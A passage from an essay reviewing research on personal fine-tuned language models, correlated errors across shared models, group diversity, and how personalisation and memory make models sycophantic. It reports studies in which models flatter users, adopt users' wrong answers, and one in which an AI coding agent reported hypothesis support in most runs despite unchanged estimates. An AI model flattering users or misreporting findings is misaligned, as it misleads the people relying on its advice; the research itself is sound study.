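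Their own method makes use of this. They trained a bank of 32 shared components on other users' data. For each request, the system uses the person's history and the question to pick four components and mix them. It then makes a final correction using eight numbers trained on that person's data, compared with 4.19 million numbers in a private adapter they also tested. On the film task, the system got 63.4% right with the chosen components alone and 64.5% with the eight personal numbers added. Replacing the chosen components with random ones lowered the score to 49.7%, so most of the personal information lay in the choice of components.

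This weakens the case for giving everyone their own weights. A company could keep one bank of components for all its customers and still get better results than with a private adapter for each. But the bank contains only patterns that appeared in other people's data. Someone who tags films by the quality of their weather would need a component that nobody else's data would have produced. Average scores don't show how well the method works for such people, who matter most for cognitive diversity.

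LaMP also doesn't test whether personal models differ from one another. A model can match its owner's headlines more closely while giving the same business advice as everyone else's model. A better experiment would train an adapter for each of a hundred people, ask all hundred models the same open-ended questions, and compare how much the models' answers vary with how much the owners' answers do. It should also include models tuned from other base models, for the reason that Jo and colleagues give.

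### Imitating one writer

There is less evidence about whether tuning can reproduce a person's whole way of writing. In *How Complex Are Individual Differences?*, Gwern recalls seeing a version of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, trained on years of chat logs to imitate him. He was horrified at first, then laughed. By contrast, he says in his proposal for guardian angels that putting 100,000 tokens of his writing into a chatbot's prompt does not make it write like him.

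The comparison is suggestive, but it isn't a fair test of weights against prompts, because only the chatbot had been through post-training. Gwern also says that OpenAI blocks requests to write in a named author's style, apparently because of copyright. A chatbot may therefore fail to imitate someone because its developer doesn't want it to.

His experience with fiction also suggests that better prompts can close some of the gap. Over two years, he got steadily better results from ordinary chatbots by giving them useful names and keywords, asking them to brainstorm many possibilities, and having them criticise each draft line by line. He concludes that much of what seemed to be missing was effort, since a chatbot by default gives the first conventional answer.

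Schaeffer and colleagues found something similar when they told models to answer as a poet known for startling images and no clichés. The effective rank of the answers, the measure Burtch used for computer programs, rose from about 44 to 120, and the share of classifiable answers that gave the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of different ideas rose only from about 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. Like the personas in the story experiment, the instruction made the models less predictable without making them resemble any particular user.

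### Learning while in use

The models in these experiments stop learning when training ends. The usual way to keep a model learning from its owner, as geohot wants, is dynamic evaluation. The model predicts the next piece of text, compares its prediction with what the owner wrote, and slightly adjusts its weights to make that text more likely. After many repetitions, it predicts the owner's writing better than a frozen model would, but it uses more computing power.

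Gwern relies on a 2024 study of this method by Rannen-Triki and colleagues at Google DeepMind. By his account, it describes a trade-off between model size, prompt length, and how freely the weights can change, so an owner who lets the weights change can use a smaller model or a shorter prompt. The benefit is greatest when the owner's text differs most from the model's original training data, so people with unusual views or ways of writing should gain more than average people. Adapters did roughly as well as updating all the weights, but Gwern expects them to fall behind as an owner's data accumulates.

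Constantly updating a model on one person's data can also make it lose what it learned before, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A model that trained every day on a florist's messages might get better at writing to her customers but worse at arithmetic. The standard remedy is replay, which mixes a small amount of general text into the personal data. Gwern considers the problem largely solved for large models because they have plenty of spare capacity, and says public collections of text will do if the original training data is unavailable. But general text reflects how other people write, so heavy replay could make the model more like all the other personal models.

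A model may also be unable to use what it was trained on. Gwern points out that models generally use a fact better when it is in the prompt than when they have only been trained on it. A model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer "What is B?" Models can also miss negations in their training data. If a diary said "I no longer think we should ban cars", a model trained on it might learn the opinion its owner had given up.

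Gwern suggests restating each document in several ways and adding questions and answers about it, so that the model can reach the same fact in more than one way. This agrees with Fortier and colleagues' finding that an unlikely metaphor needed several repetitions. The need for repetition also suggests that recent or one-off facts, such as a change of mind or a new address, belong in the prompt. Training is better suited to habits that show up in thousands of examples and that the owner may never have put into words.

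Few people have thousands of useful examples. *Training Specialist LLMs on Your Phone* (2026) notes that the standard OPPU version of LaMP selects the hundred or so users with the longest histories for each task, so the results in the table describe people with unusually large amounts of data. When Sui and colleagues allowed only one past example per person, a private adapter sorted 79.3% of news articles correctly, compared with 78.3% without any personal data. A full history raised the adapter's accuracy only to 80.1%. Their own method reached 80.6% with a single example because it could also use what it had learned from other people.

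More data of the same kind may not help much either. Gwern argues that ordinary life is repetitive and that people seldom write about the choices that would reveal most about them. Ten thousand messages about who is collecting the children are little help in predicting whether someone would report a friend for fraud. He would rather have the model ask questions, and he already uses a prompt that makes a chatbot read an interview, think of many possible questions, guess several answers to each, and ask him the most interesting one. This way, a model could learn as much about a bus driver with only a few years of text messages as about a prolific essayist. But a company could put the driver's answers into a shared model's prompt as easily as the driver could use them to train an adapter.

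### Whether a person fits in ten kilobytes

geohot would consider it a sad future if everything unique about a person did fit in a ten-kilobyte file, because people would then be small variations on one mind that they had no say over.

Ten kilobytes is 10,000 bytes, or 80,000 bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. This is far more than anyone needs to single out one person. Each well-chosen question halves the number of people left, and

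log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 32.9

so 33 questions are enough to pick out anyone among eight billion. But singling someone out is not the same as reproducing them. A passport number identifies its holder and says nothing about how they would vote or what they would find funny.

The file also holds less than 80,000 bits of information if its owner writes it in ordinary English. Gwern cites Claude Shannon's estimate that a character of English carries only about one bit, because readers can guess most letters from the ones before. Ten thousand characters, or about 1,700 words, therefore carry roughly 10,000 bits.

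Whether that is enough depends on what the file has to reproduce. Gwern estimates that intelligence and personality tests yield between 1 and 100 bits, yet they predict a good deal about how people behave. He also cites a 1986 estimate by the psychologist Thomas Landauer that an adult remembers about a billion bits of what they have learned, which would take about 100,000 files of English to hold. Much of this, such as the meanings of common words, is the same for millions of people, so a description of what makes one person different could be far shorter. But the file would still be too small to hold a retired nurse's memories of her patients.

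Values and personality may fit much better than memories, because a person's opinions are related to one another. Someone's views on a few questions allow a good guess at many others, so describing their answers to 80,000 yes-or-no questions would take far fewer than the 80,000 bits needed if the answers were unrelated. This is why Gwern thinks the main differences in personality and moral values may need only thousands of bits.

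It seems odd, then, that he also finds prompts poor at conveying a person. He thinks this is because text in a prompt mostly helps a model find something it has already learned. If a user writes that she is a vegetarian who distrusts experts, the model can fill in the rest from the many similar people in its training data. The result may describe that type of person well but describe her poorly, and more text will not help if the model has never learned anything like her.

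Gwern's estimate also assumes the right code for the differences, and English may be a bad one. A better code might look like Sui and colleagues' eight numbers, which take up 16 bytes (128 bits) and improved predictions about a person even after the system had used that person's history. But nobody could have typed them into a settings page, because they are positions on scales that the system learned from other users. They also have no meaning without the system's shared components.

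So geohot could be right about the prompt even if he is wrong about the size of the file. What makes a person's judgement distinctive might fit into far less than ten kilobytes, in a form that only a trained model can read. Nearly all of the model would then be the same for everyone. He might find that future just as sad, but two people with the same model and different personal numbers could still get very different answers.

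## When variety among models helps a group

If personal models did differ from one another, a group whose members used them would have more variety but would not necessarily make better decisions, because each model might be worse than the shared one. How much worse the models can be without harming the group's decisions depends on whether they make the same errors and on how the group uses their advice.

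### Three advisers and a vote

Suppose three advisers each answer yes-or-no questions wrongly 10% of the time, and a committee follows the majority. If the advisers are copies of one model, they all fail together and the committee is wrong 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, the committee is wrong only when at least two of them err on the same question. For an error rate of e, the probability of this is

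3e²(1 − e) + e³

which is 2.8% when e is 10%.

Independent advisers can therefore be individually worse and still reach better majority decisions. If each errs 15% of the time, the committee is wrong 6.1% of the time. The advantage disappears when each errs about 19.6% of the time, which brings the committee's error rate back to 10%. If each errs 25% of the time, the committee is wrong 15.6% of the time and would do better with the copies.

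Real advisers usually share some errors but not all. Suppose each of three advisers is still wrong 10% of the time, but all three get the same 5% of questions wrong, and their other errors are independent. Their majority vote is then wrong 5.8% of the time. Even a thousand such advisers would lower this only to 5%, because voting can't correct errors they all make.

Most people who ask a model for advice don't vote on the answer. If a thousand shopkeepers each follow an adviser that is wrong 10% of the time, an average of a hundred will be misled, whether or not the advisers are copies. But copies that face the same question will mislead either all thousand shopkeepers or none. Variety here doesn't change the average number of mistakes, but it makes them less likely to happen all at once, which is the benefit Ahn sees for investment firms.

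### Two firms and one algorithm

Sharing an adviser can also lower the average quality of decisions. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own recruiter or use an algorithm. The algorithm is more accurate than either recruiter, but it gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

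To put numbers on this, suppose there are three candidates, worth 100, 50 and 0 to either firm. Suppose also that rankings follow the Mallows model, one of the standard models of ranking errors that Kleinberg and Raghavan use. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order makes a ranking less likely by a fixed factor. Let the factor be 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm, so that a recruiter puts the best candidate first 57% of the time and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The average value of the person each firm hires is then:

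| Rankings used | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms use their own recruiters | 62.1 | 62.1 |
| A uses the algorithm, B uses its recruiter | 64.1 | 61.4 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 61.9 | 61.9 |

Firm A gains 2 points by switching to the algorithm. Firm B loses because A now takes the best candidate more often, but B can recover some of the loss by switching too. Each firm has acted sensibly, yet both end up slightly worse off than when they started, and neither can gain by switching back alone.

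The harm falls on whichever firm hires second. If the algorithm wrongly ranks a good candidate last, both firms miss her, whereas a separate recruiter would give her another chance. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee that has made one hire and wants another. It could take the next name on its list, or meet again the next day and rank the remaining candidates afresh. In many cases ranking them afresh is better, even if the committee's judgment is no more accurate the next day.

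They prove that such a trap exists for any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. One is that when two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice is better on average than its second. The other is that a firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking.

The losses in their examples are small. In one, the two firms lose about 4%. In another, with three firms, the average value of a hire falls from 0.552 to 0.551. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing the algorithm does no harm. A much better algorithm also removes the problem. If the algorithm's factor in the table were 3 instead of 2.2, both firms would average 65.4 using it.

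*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that firms choosing selfishly always achieve at least half the total value of the best possible arrangement, however many firms and sources of advice there are. A loss of half would be large, but it is the worst case. The proof assumes that each source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If the advice is systematically biased, the loss can be larger.

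This is a better argument for a second opinion than for a personal model. In the example, the useful variety comes from human recruiters, and two separate rankings are enough because only two firms are competing.

### The same people rejected everywhere

An average across firms says little about what happens to the applicants. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, use the term outcome homogenisation for cases where the same people get a bad result from every decision-maker. To measure it, they compare the share of people whom every system fails with the share they would expect if the failures were unrelated:

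H = share failed by every system / (f₁ × f₂ × ... × fₖ)

where f₁, f₂ and so on are the failure rates of the individual systems. Suppose three banks each wrongly refuse 10% of applicants. If their mistakes were unrelated, all three would refuse 0.1% of applicants. If they actually all refuse 2%, H is 20.

Bommasani and colleagues found that systems trained on the same records generally had a higher H than systems trained on different records from the same source. The two sets were almost equally accurate, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the difference.

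Sharing a base model had less predictable effects. In tests on photographs, systems trained from scratch were more likely to fail the same people as one another than systems built on a shared base. Among systems with a shared base, fine-tuning it made failures less uniform than leaving it fixed and training only a simple classifier on top. In tests on text, a light form of tuning that left 99.92% of the base's weights unchanged produced about as much variety in failures as full fine-tuning. That is encouraging for personal adapters, which also change a model only slightly. But the text systems did different jobs, such as sorting news and judging film reviews, and the researchers could compare their failures only by gender, not person by person.

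Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, simulated hiring with real CVs and 20 language models. All firms used the same job description, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants its model ranked highest. If every firm used the same model, 75% of applicants would get no interview. If 20 firms each chose at random, 0.3% would get none. When 20 firms used different models, about 20% got none, though some may have been unsuitable for the job.

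So replacing one model with twenty helped many applicants, though much less than twenty independent judgements would have. But when each firm had exactly one job to fill, applicants who got a job ended up with employers they liked better if all the firms used the same model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could choose. The firms did worst with one shared model and best when each used the latest model from one of five companies. Those models' errors were more alike than those of models picked at random, but for the firms, accuracy mattered more than extra variety.

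### How often models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues also examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. The more accurate two models were, the more similar their errors, even when the models came from different companies.

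Using the same results, Jo and colleagues showed that question difficulty explains much of this agreement. Correcting for difficulty matters when judging whether models are more alike than they should be. It matters less to a committee, which will be wrong whether its advisers share a bias or the question is hard. But if the question is hard for every model, giving each committee member a personal model won't help.

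Some options are also more tempting than others. Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this when they compared 38 models on ten sets of questions in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They also estimated how differently each pair of models wrote by compressing their answers to open-ended questions together, since texts with shared patterns make a smaller file. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, the pairs that wrote most alike scored 0.167 for shared errors, compared with 0.086 for the pairs that wrote most differently.

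How similar the answers were in meaning made almost no difference. The most similar pairs scored 0.141, and the least similar scored 0.139. Two models that both compare time to a river are therefore not especially likely to make the same mistake in physics. The similarity Jiang and colleagues found in open-ended answers is weak evidence that a vote among those models would fail.

Direct tests of combining models are still discouraging. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The paper attributes this to shared errors, since models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. Some of the loss probably also comes from weak models outvoting strong ones, because all votes count equally.

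In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%, so no way of choosing among their answers could have scored above 94.8%. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and choosing a model that was right whenever there was one would have raised this to 96.7%. But Chen's software for predicting which model to trust achieved almost none of that gain.

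The same difficulty arises in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

### Diverse problem-solvers

People can also combine their abilities by improving on one another's work. The best-known mathematical argument for cognitive diversity concerns this case. In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Hong and Page found that a team picked at random can do better than a team of the best individuals. Page later wrote that this was as true as 1 + 1 = 2.

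In their simulation, 2,000 points form a circle, and each has a random value. Every problem-solver has three different step sizes between 1 and 20. A solver with steps of 3, 7 and 12 looks 3 points ahead and moves there if the value is higher. It then tries 7, then 12, then 3 again, until none of its steps leads to a higher value. When one solver gets stuck, the next continues from the same point. A group of ten solvers picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones beat a group of the ten that did best alone.

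Hong and Page also proved a theorem, which rests on these assumptions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- Every solver sometimes gets stuck before reaching the best solution.
- Wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.
- A second copy of a solver adds nothing to the first.

Under these assumptions, a large enough random team will outperform an equally large team of the top performers from a large enough pool.

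In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson objects that the theorem's assumptions already contain its conclusion. She gives the example of six solvers, one for each face of a die. Fifty rolls will almost certainly produce a team that includes all six, who together can always reach the best solution. Rolling 10,000 times and keeping the best fifty will produce only copies of the one best solver, which sometimes gets stuck. An employer cannot choose from thousands of clones, so Thompson concludes that the theorem has no bearing on hiring. She also finds that the theorem, as Hong and Page stated it, is false unless every solution has a different value.

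Clones are less far-fetched when the solvers are AI models, because a company can supply fifty copies of its best one. The theorem then makes a simple but correct point, that copies which always fail in the same places cannot help one another. But copies of a language model don't always fail in the same places, because their answers vary randomly, as the repeated runs by Alizadeh and colleagues showed.

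Thompson reproduced the simulation too, but she attributes the result to randomness rather than diversity. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median random team.

One reply is that the useful kind of diversity is the range of approaches a team covers. *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?* explains that members with different methods set off in different directions and are less likely to get stuck in the same place. Thompson's own data fit this account. In her printed example, the ten best solvers have only 10 of the 20 step sizes between them, while the ten random solvers have 19. The measure she tested doesn't capture this range because it compares solvers' steps position by position. It treats 1-2-3 and 3-1-2 as completely different, although solvers with those steps get stuck at the same points.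 Her test is therefore stronger evidence against the measure than against diversity.

That isn't enough to support the broader claim. According to *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, which repeated Hong and Page's work, diversity may sometimes beat ability, but their models cannot reliably show when. One reason is that the points have random values, so a good solution gives no hint about where to find a better one. Expertise is more useful on problems where good solutions do give such hints. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more for estimating quantities, while individual ability tended to matter more for difficult technical problems.

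Hong and Page also assume that all the solvers agree on which of two solutions is better. People with different values may not agree, and people with the same values may receive misleading reports. When Alizadeh and colleagues told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it reported support in 90% of its runs, up from 10%, although its estimates hardly changed. A research group gains little from varied methods if each member's assistant reports the conclusion its user wanted.

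### Settling on an answer too early

A group can also make a worse choice by agreeing too soon. The philosopher Kevin Zollman showed this in papers from 2007 and 2010, using simulated scientists who choose between an old treatment and a new one. They know how well the old treatment works, but not that the new one is slightly better. Each scientist uses whichever treatment currently looks better and learns from the results, including those that colleagues share. When all the scientists shared results with each other, they reached agreement faster, but they settled on the worse treatment more often than when each heard from only a few others.

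Bad luck early on can lead a group of scientists to abandon a better treatment. Suppose the old treatment cures 50% of patients and the new one 55%. A trial of the new treatment on 20 patients has about a 13% chance of curing eight or fewer. If every scientist hears of such a result at once, they may all return to the old treatment, and nobody will collect the data that would show their mistake. If only a few hear of it, the others will keep testing the new one.

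Later work found that the effect depends on the problem being hard. In 2017, Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the model with a wider range of settings and found that limiting communication helped mainly when there were few scientists, small trials and little difference between the treatments. Otherwise it mostly slowed everyone down. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues more broadly that groups do better if they keep considering alternatives for a while. The diversity has to be temporary, because scientists who never share results cannot benefit from one another's discoveries.

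A shared assistant that gives every doctor the same reading of an early trial could have the same effect as Zollman's fully connected community. Some doctors might keep testing the new treatment if they had personal models, if a second shared model weighed the evidence differently, or if a funder paid a few hospitals to continue.

### How many distinct models are enough

The arithmetic of averaging gives a simple answer for estimates, such as next year's sales. Suppose N advisers are equally accurate, none has a consistent bias, and the errors of every pair have the same correlation, ρ (rho). Averaging their estimates leaves this share of a single adviser's squared error:

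ρ + (1 − ρ)/N

Adding advisers shrinks the second term but not the first. Ten advisers remove 90% of the error that averaging can remove, and a hundred remove 99%, whatever the correlation. The table shows the squared error that remains at a correlation of 0.2, typical of human forecasters, and at 0.77, which *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found for models from three companies.

| Number of advisers | Correlation of 0.2 | Correlation of 0.77 |
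|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 47% | 85% |
| 10 | 28% | 79% |
| 100 | 21% | 77% |

Going from ten advisers to a hundred makes little difference in either column, but lowering the correlation makes a large difference. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar limit applies to yes-or-no answers. If models' errors are correlated, even the best way of combining their answers leaves some error that adding more models cannot remove.

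By this reasoning, ten models that companies trained in very different ways would serve a group better than a million adapters that shared the errors of one base model. Personal models would do better if their owners' data made them fail on different questions, but nobody has measured how correlated personal models' errors are.

A small group can also be enough in Hong and Page's simulation. Each solver uses three step sizes, so seven well-chosen solvers can cover all 20 and would get stuck only where all 6,840 possible solvers would.

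Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, divided a fixed amount of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small language models, then repeatedly retrained each group on text its own members had written. This imitates an internet increasingly filled with AI output. A single model trained on all the text did best at first, but averaged over ten rounds, the group of four predicted real Wikipedia text best. The group of sixteen started badly because each model had so little data, then improved. The best number of models rose with more rounds of retraining, and larger models gained more from variety, so four won't always be best. Each extra model also left less data for the others, a problem that personal models avoid by starting from a shared base.

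All this supports competition among perhaps ten providers more than it supports one model per person, provided the ten differ. People also need access to more than one of them. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) found that leading models had distinct priorities when making clinical decisions, but noted that patients deal only with the model available where they are treated. If ten hospitals each used a different model, the country would have variety, but each patient would still get only one model's opinion.

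Ten may be far too few when a group is searching for a rare idea and only one member has to find it. If each model independently has a 1% chance of suggesting the true cause of a puzzling disease, the chance that at least one of N models does so is

1 − 0.99ᴺ

If each model independently has a 1% chance of making the right suggestion, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for ten models, 63% for a hundred and 99% for five hundred. A large population of personal models could therefore be valuable, as long as somebody recognised the right suggestion among hundreds of wrong ones. The models would also need to contain their owners' unusual ideas, and Fortier and colleagues found that tuning tends to miss an unusual idea that appears only once.

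## Whether a personal model narrows its owner's views

A personal model that learns its owner's unusual ideas will also learn their mistakes. People who used such models could keep thinking differently from one another while each heard little except their own opinions.

### How a model learns its owner's errors

Training a model to predict what one person would write gives it no way to separate their good judgement from their bad judgement. If a landlord knows a lot about boilers and distrusts every tenant under thirty, a model that predicts his emails well will reproduce both the knowledge and the distrust. It can reinforce that distrust without flattering him, just by sorting applications the way he would.

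Training a model to please its owner can also strengthen an error with each round. Gwern, for example, wants to test whether his prototype improves when he trains it on answers he has accepted or edited. Suppose 60% of the drafts from the landlord's model support his view of young tenants. He accepts 90% of those drafts and 30% of the others, then trains the model on the ones he accepted. If the model learns to reproduce that mixture, 82% of its next drafts will support his view. Repeating the process will raise the share to 93%, then 98%. This training would also strengthen his sound opinions about boilers, but it gives him no way to tell which opinions are sound.

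Gwern wants a model to ask its owner when it is unsure what is good. He thinks drift in the model's values is acceptable if it is slow and subtle enough not to matter much within one lifetime. But asking the owner can't expose a mistake that the owner shares.

Shared models go through a similar process when companies train them on many people's ratings, usually with a method called RLHF. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user, when agreeable answers are over-represented among the highest-scoring ones. Pooling ratings cancels out many opinions that only a few raters hold, such as the landlord's, but not a liking for agreement that most raters share. A model trained on one person's ratings could absorb both that person's unusual opinions and their liking for agreement.

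Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, measured the preference for agreeable answers in three large collections of ratings. Overall, raters chose the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, and the preference was often strongest where the user was right. But on Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers to their own questions, users who made an invalid moral claim preferred the more agreeable answer by 23 percentage points. For the same kind of claim in a collection built to study diverse values, raters preferred the less agreeable answer by 2 points. Someone rating their own model is in much the same position as a Chatbot Arena user.

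An owner may also mistake the model's agreement for evidence. United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a mathematical model in which a chatbot affirms a user's hunch, the user returns with a bolder version, and the cycle repeats until the user is almost certain of something false. Suppose a user thinks an idea has a 50% chance of being true and expects the chatbot to agree with 80% of true ideas and 40% of false ones. Each agreement doubles the odds the user gives the idea, so five of them raise the user's confidence to 97%, even if the chatbot actually agrees with every idea, true or false.

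United Nations University says that this happens however sceptical the user is at first. In the example, though, it happens only because the user doesn't realise that the chatbot agrees with everything. A user who knew this would stay at 50%. Owners of personal models could easily make the same mistake. Gwern writes that people can trust a model that captures their values and personality as much as they trust themselves, but the agreement of a model that similar to them gives their views little independent support.

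### Who decides how far a model may adapt

Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, treat the narrowing of views as one risk among many. They define a personalised model as one whose probability for each next word depends on the user, U, as well as on the words so far:

p(next word | words so far, U)

Personalisation can give users faster answers, a sense of ownership and respect for their own values. When someone asked one system what a wedding looks like, it presented a Western wedding, whereas a personalised model could begin with the user's own culture. Personalisation can also create dependence, enable profiling, reduce privacy and reinforce a person's biases. If enough people's biases harden, society becomes polarised.

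Many of these benefits and risks have the same cause. A model that adapts to each user's values stops one culture from setting the default for everyone, but it can also keep each user from encountering other people's values. Kirk and colleagues don't estimate which effect would be larger.

Inferring a user's traits from behaviour reportedly makes profiling more likely, while asking for explicit ratings does more to reinforce the user's existing choices. By that reasoning, training once on an owner's old emails should narrow their views less than training repeatedly on answers they have approved.

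Kirk and colleagues propose setting limits in three tiers. The law would forbid some things, such as generating incitement to genocide. Within the law, each company or community of developers would set its own rules, so one might allow a far-right or far-left assistant and another only a moderate one. Users would decide the rest, such as style and reading level.

Private ownership weakens the middle tier because developers have little practical control over weights on someone else's computer. The law is unlikely to replace that control, since agreeing too much with an owner is much less serious than speech the law prohibits, such as inciting genocide. The owner would have to decide whether to correct the model, but may be the last person to notice the problem.

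### What agreeable AI does to people

Most evidence on sycophancy comes from shared models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (2026) that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, including when users described deception or illegal acts. They then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In one, which the paper's 2025 preprint describes in detail, people spent eight rounds discussing a past conflict from their own lives with an AI that the researchers had made either sycophantic or not.

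The Decoder reports that the sycophantic AI left people 25% more convinced that they were in the right. When participants wrote letters to the other person in the conflict, half of those who had used the sycophantic AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with three-quarters of the others.

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments in which 3,285 people briefly discussed gun control, abortion, immigration or healthcare with a chatbot. They prompted some chatbots to validate the participant's view and others to question it. The validating chatbots made people's political opinions more extreme and more certain, and the questioning ones made them less extreme and less certain.

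*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes research whose third experiment compared chatbots that supplied facts on the participant's side with chatbots that only offered validation. The one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in opinion, while the validation made the conversation enjoyable. A personal model that imitates its owner could therefore narrow their views even without flattering them, because it would tend to pick the facts its owner would have picked.

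More extreme opinions can also make a population look more diverse. If one person moves from 40 to 30 on a hundred-point scale and another from 60 to 70, the gap between them doubles. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) warns that echo chambers around individual users could erode the diversity of viewpoints, but they could also push people further apart while making each less willing to change. If most people moved towards one of two poles, the average difference between people could rise while the number of distinct positions fell.

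These were short conversations, and a longer trial found less of an effect. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal problems with it twelve times over three weeks. Compared with the neutral AI, the sycophantic one had no significant effect on people's certainty or intellectual humility. It did make them slightly less satisfied with their interactions with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They also became almost as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from friends and family.

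That last result may affect the range of views someone hears more than a change in any single opinion would, since friends and family are the people most likely to object to a bad plan. But participants did not spend less time with others, and three weeks is too short to show whether they eventually would.

### Whether a model agrees more when it knows the user

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of ordinary chatbot use from 38 students, who averaged 90 requests each. It then tested how five models gave personal advice with and without information from those chats. Adding a memory profile of the user increased overly agreeable advice by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change.

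When the models explained political topics, their explanations reflected the user's views more only if the models could infer those views. GPT 4.1 Mini inferred them at least somewhat accurately for 71% of the students, and Claude for 45%. A model trained for years on its owner's messages would presumably infer the owner's views more accurately, and so reflect them more.

A model may agree with a user because the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues counted only agreement that the facts or circumstances didn't justify. They gave 14 models 3,298 messages from an invented user, designed to invite such agreement. Putting a one-paragraph profile of that user directly before the message raised unjustified agreement by 7 percentage points on average. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, so developers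 can apparently do a lot to prevent it.

The way software stores memories can make the problem much worse. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) used generated conversations in which a user expressed a plausible misconception, and then tested a model with a question on the same subject. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without the history. Mem0, MemOS and Zep are commercial memory systems that extract short notes from past chats.

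| What GPT-5.2 received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| The full earlier conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |

The notes tended to record what the user believed and leave out the assistant's objections. If the user admitted the mistake during the conversation, the rate on moral questions with Mem0 fell from 42.1% to 6.9%. Memories of a user who had been right were just as influential, correcting 72% to 87% of the models' initial mistakes on moral questions. A personal model's training data could have the same fault if it consisted of the owner's messages without the replies that proved them wrong.

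Bensal and colleagues also found that closed-weight models adopted users' wrong answers less often than open-weight ones. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model whose output helped train Inkling, adopted the user's wrong moral answer 69.8% of the time when it used the memory system Mem0. People have to build personal models on open weights, so they may start with a base model that is more likely to agree with them when they are wrong.

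Personal information sometimes makes a model more likely to object. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) gave nine models randomly chosen descriptions of users, with details such as age, education and personality. When giving advice, the models became warmer but also challenged the assumptions behind users' questions more often. When debating a user as an equal, they became more open to the user's position. In longer debates, one model abandoned its position significantly more often when its opponent argued from personal experience. The descriptions contained no political opinions, and another AI judged the answers, so this is weak evidence about a model that has detailed information about its owner's views. It does suggest that the effect of personal information depends on the role the owner gives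 the model.

All four papers tested personalisation through the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also changed weights in a separate experiment, but without using any one person's data. They picked 20 values likely to encourage agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, with AI judges told to favour either one of these values or its opposite. After 1,000 training steps, unjustified agreement was 39.9% with judges that favoured the values and 36.9% with judges that favoured their opposites. The gap had been 0.3 points after ten steps, which fits the idea that repeated training strengthens a bias, though the effect was small.

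Jain and colleagues mention an experiment closer to a personal model, in which Jones and others fine-tuned models on individuals' social media data. Many participants called the results creepy, invasive and uncanny, which suggests they were unlikely to defer to the models' opinions. No experiment has yet followed owners of privately trained models to see whether their views narrow.

### Conversations that open people up

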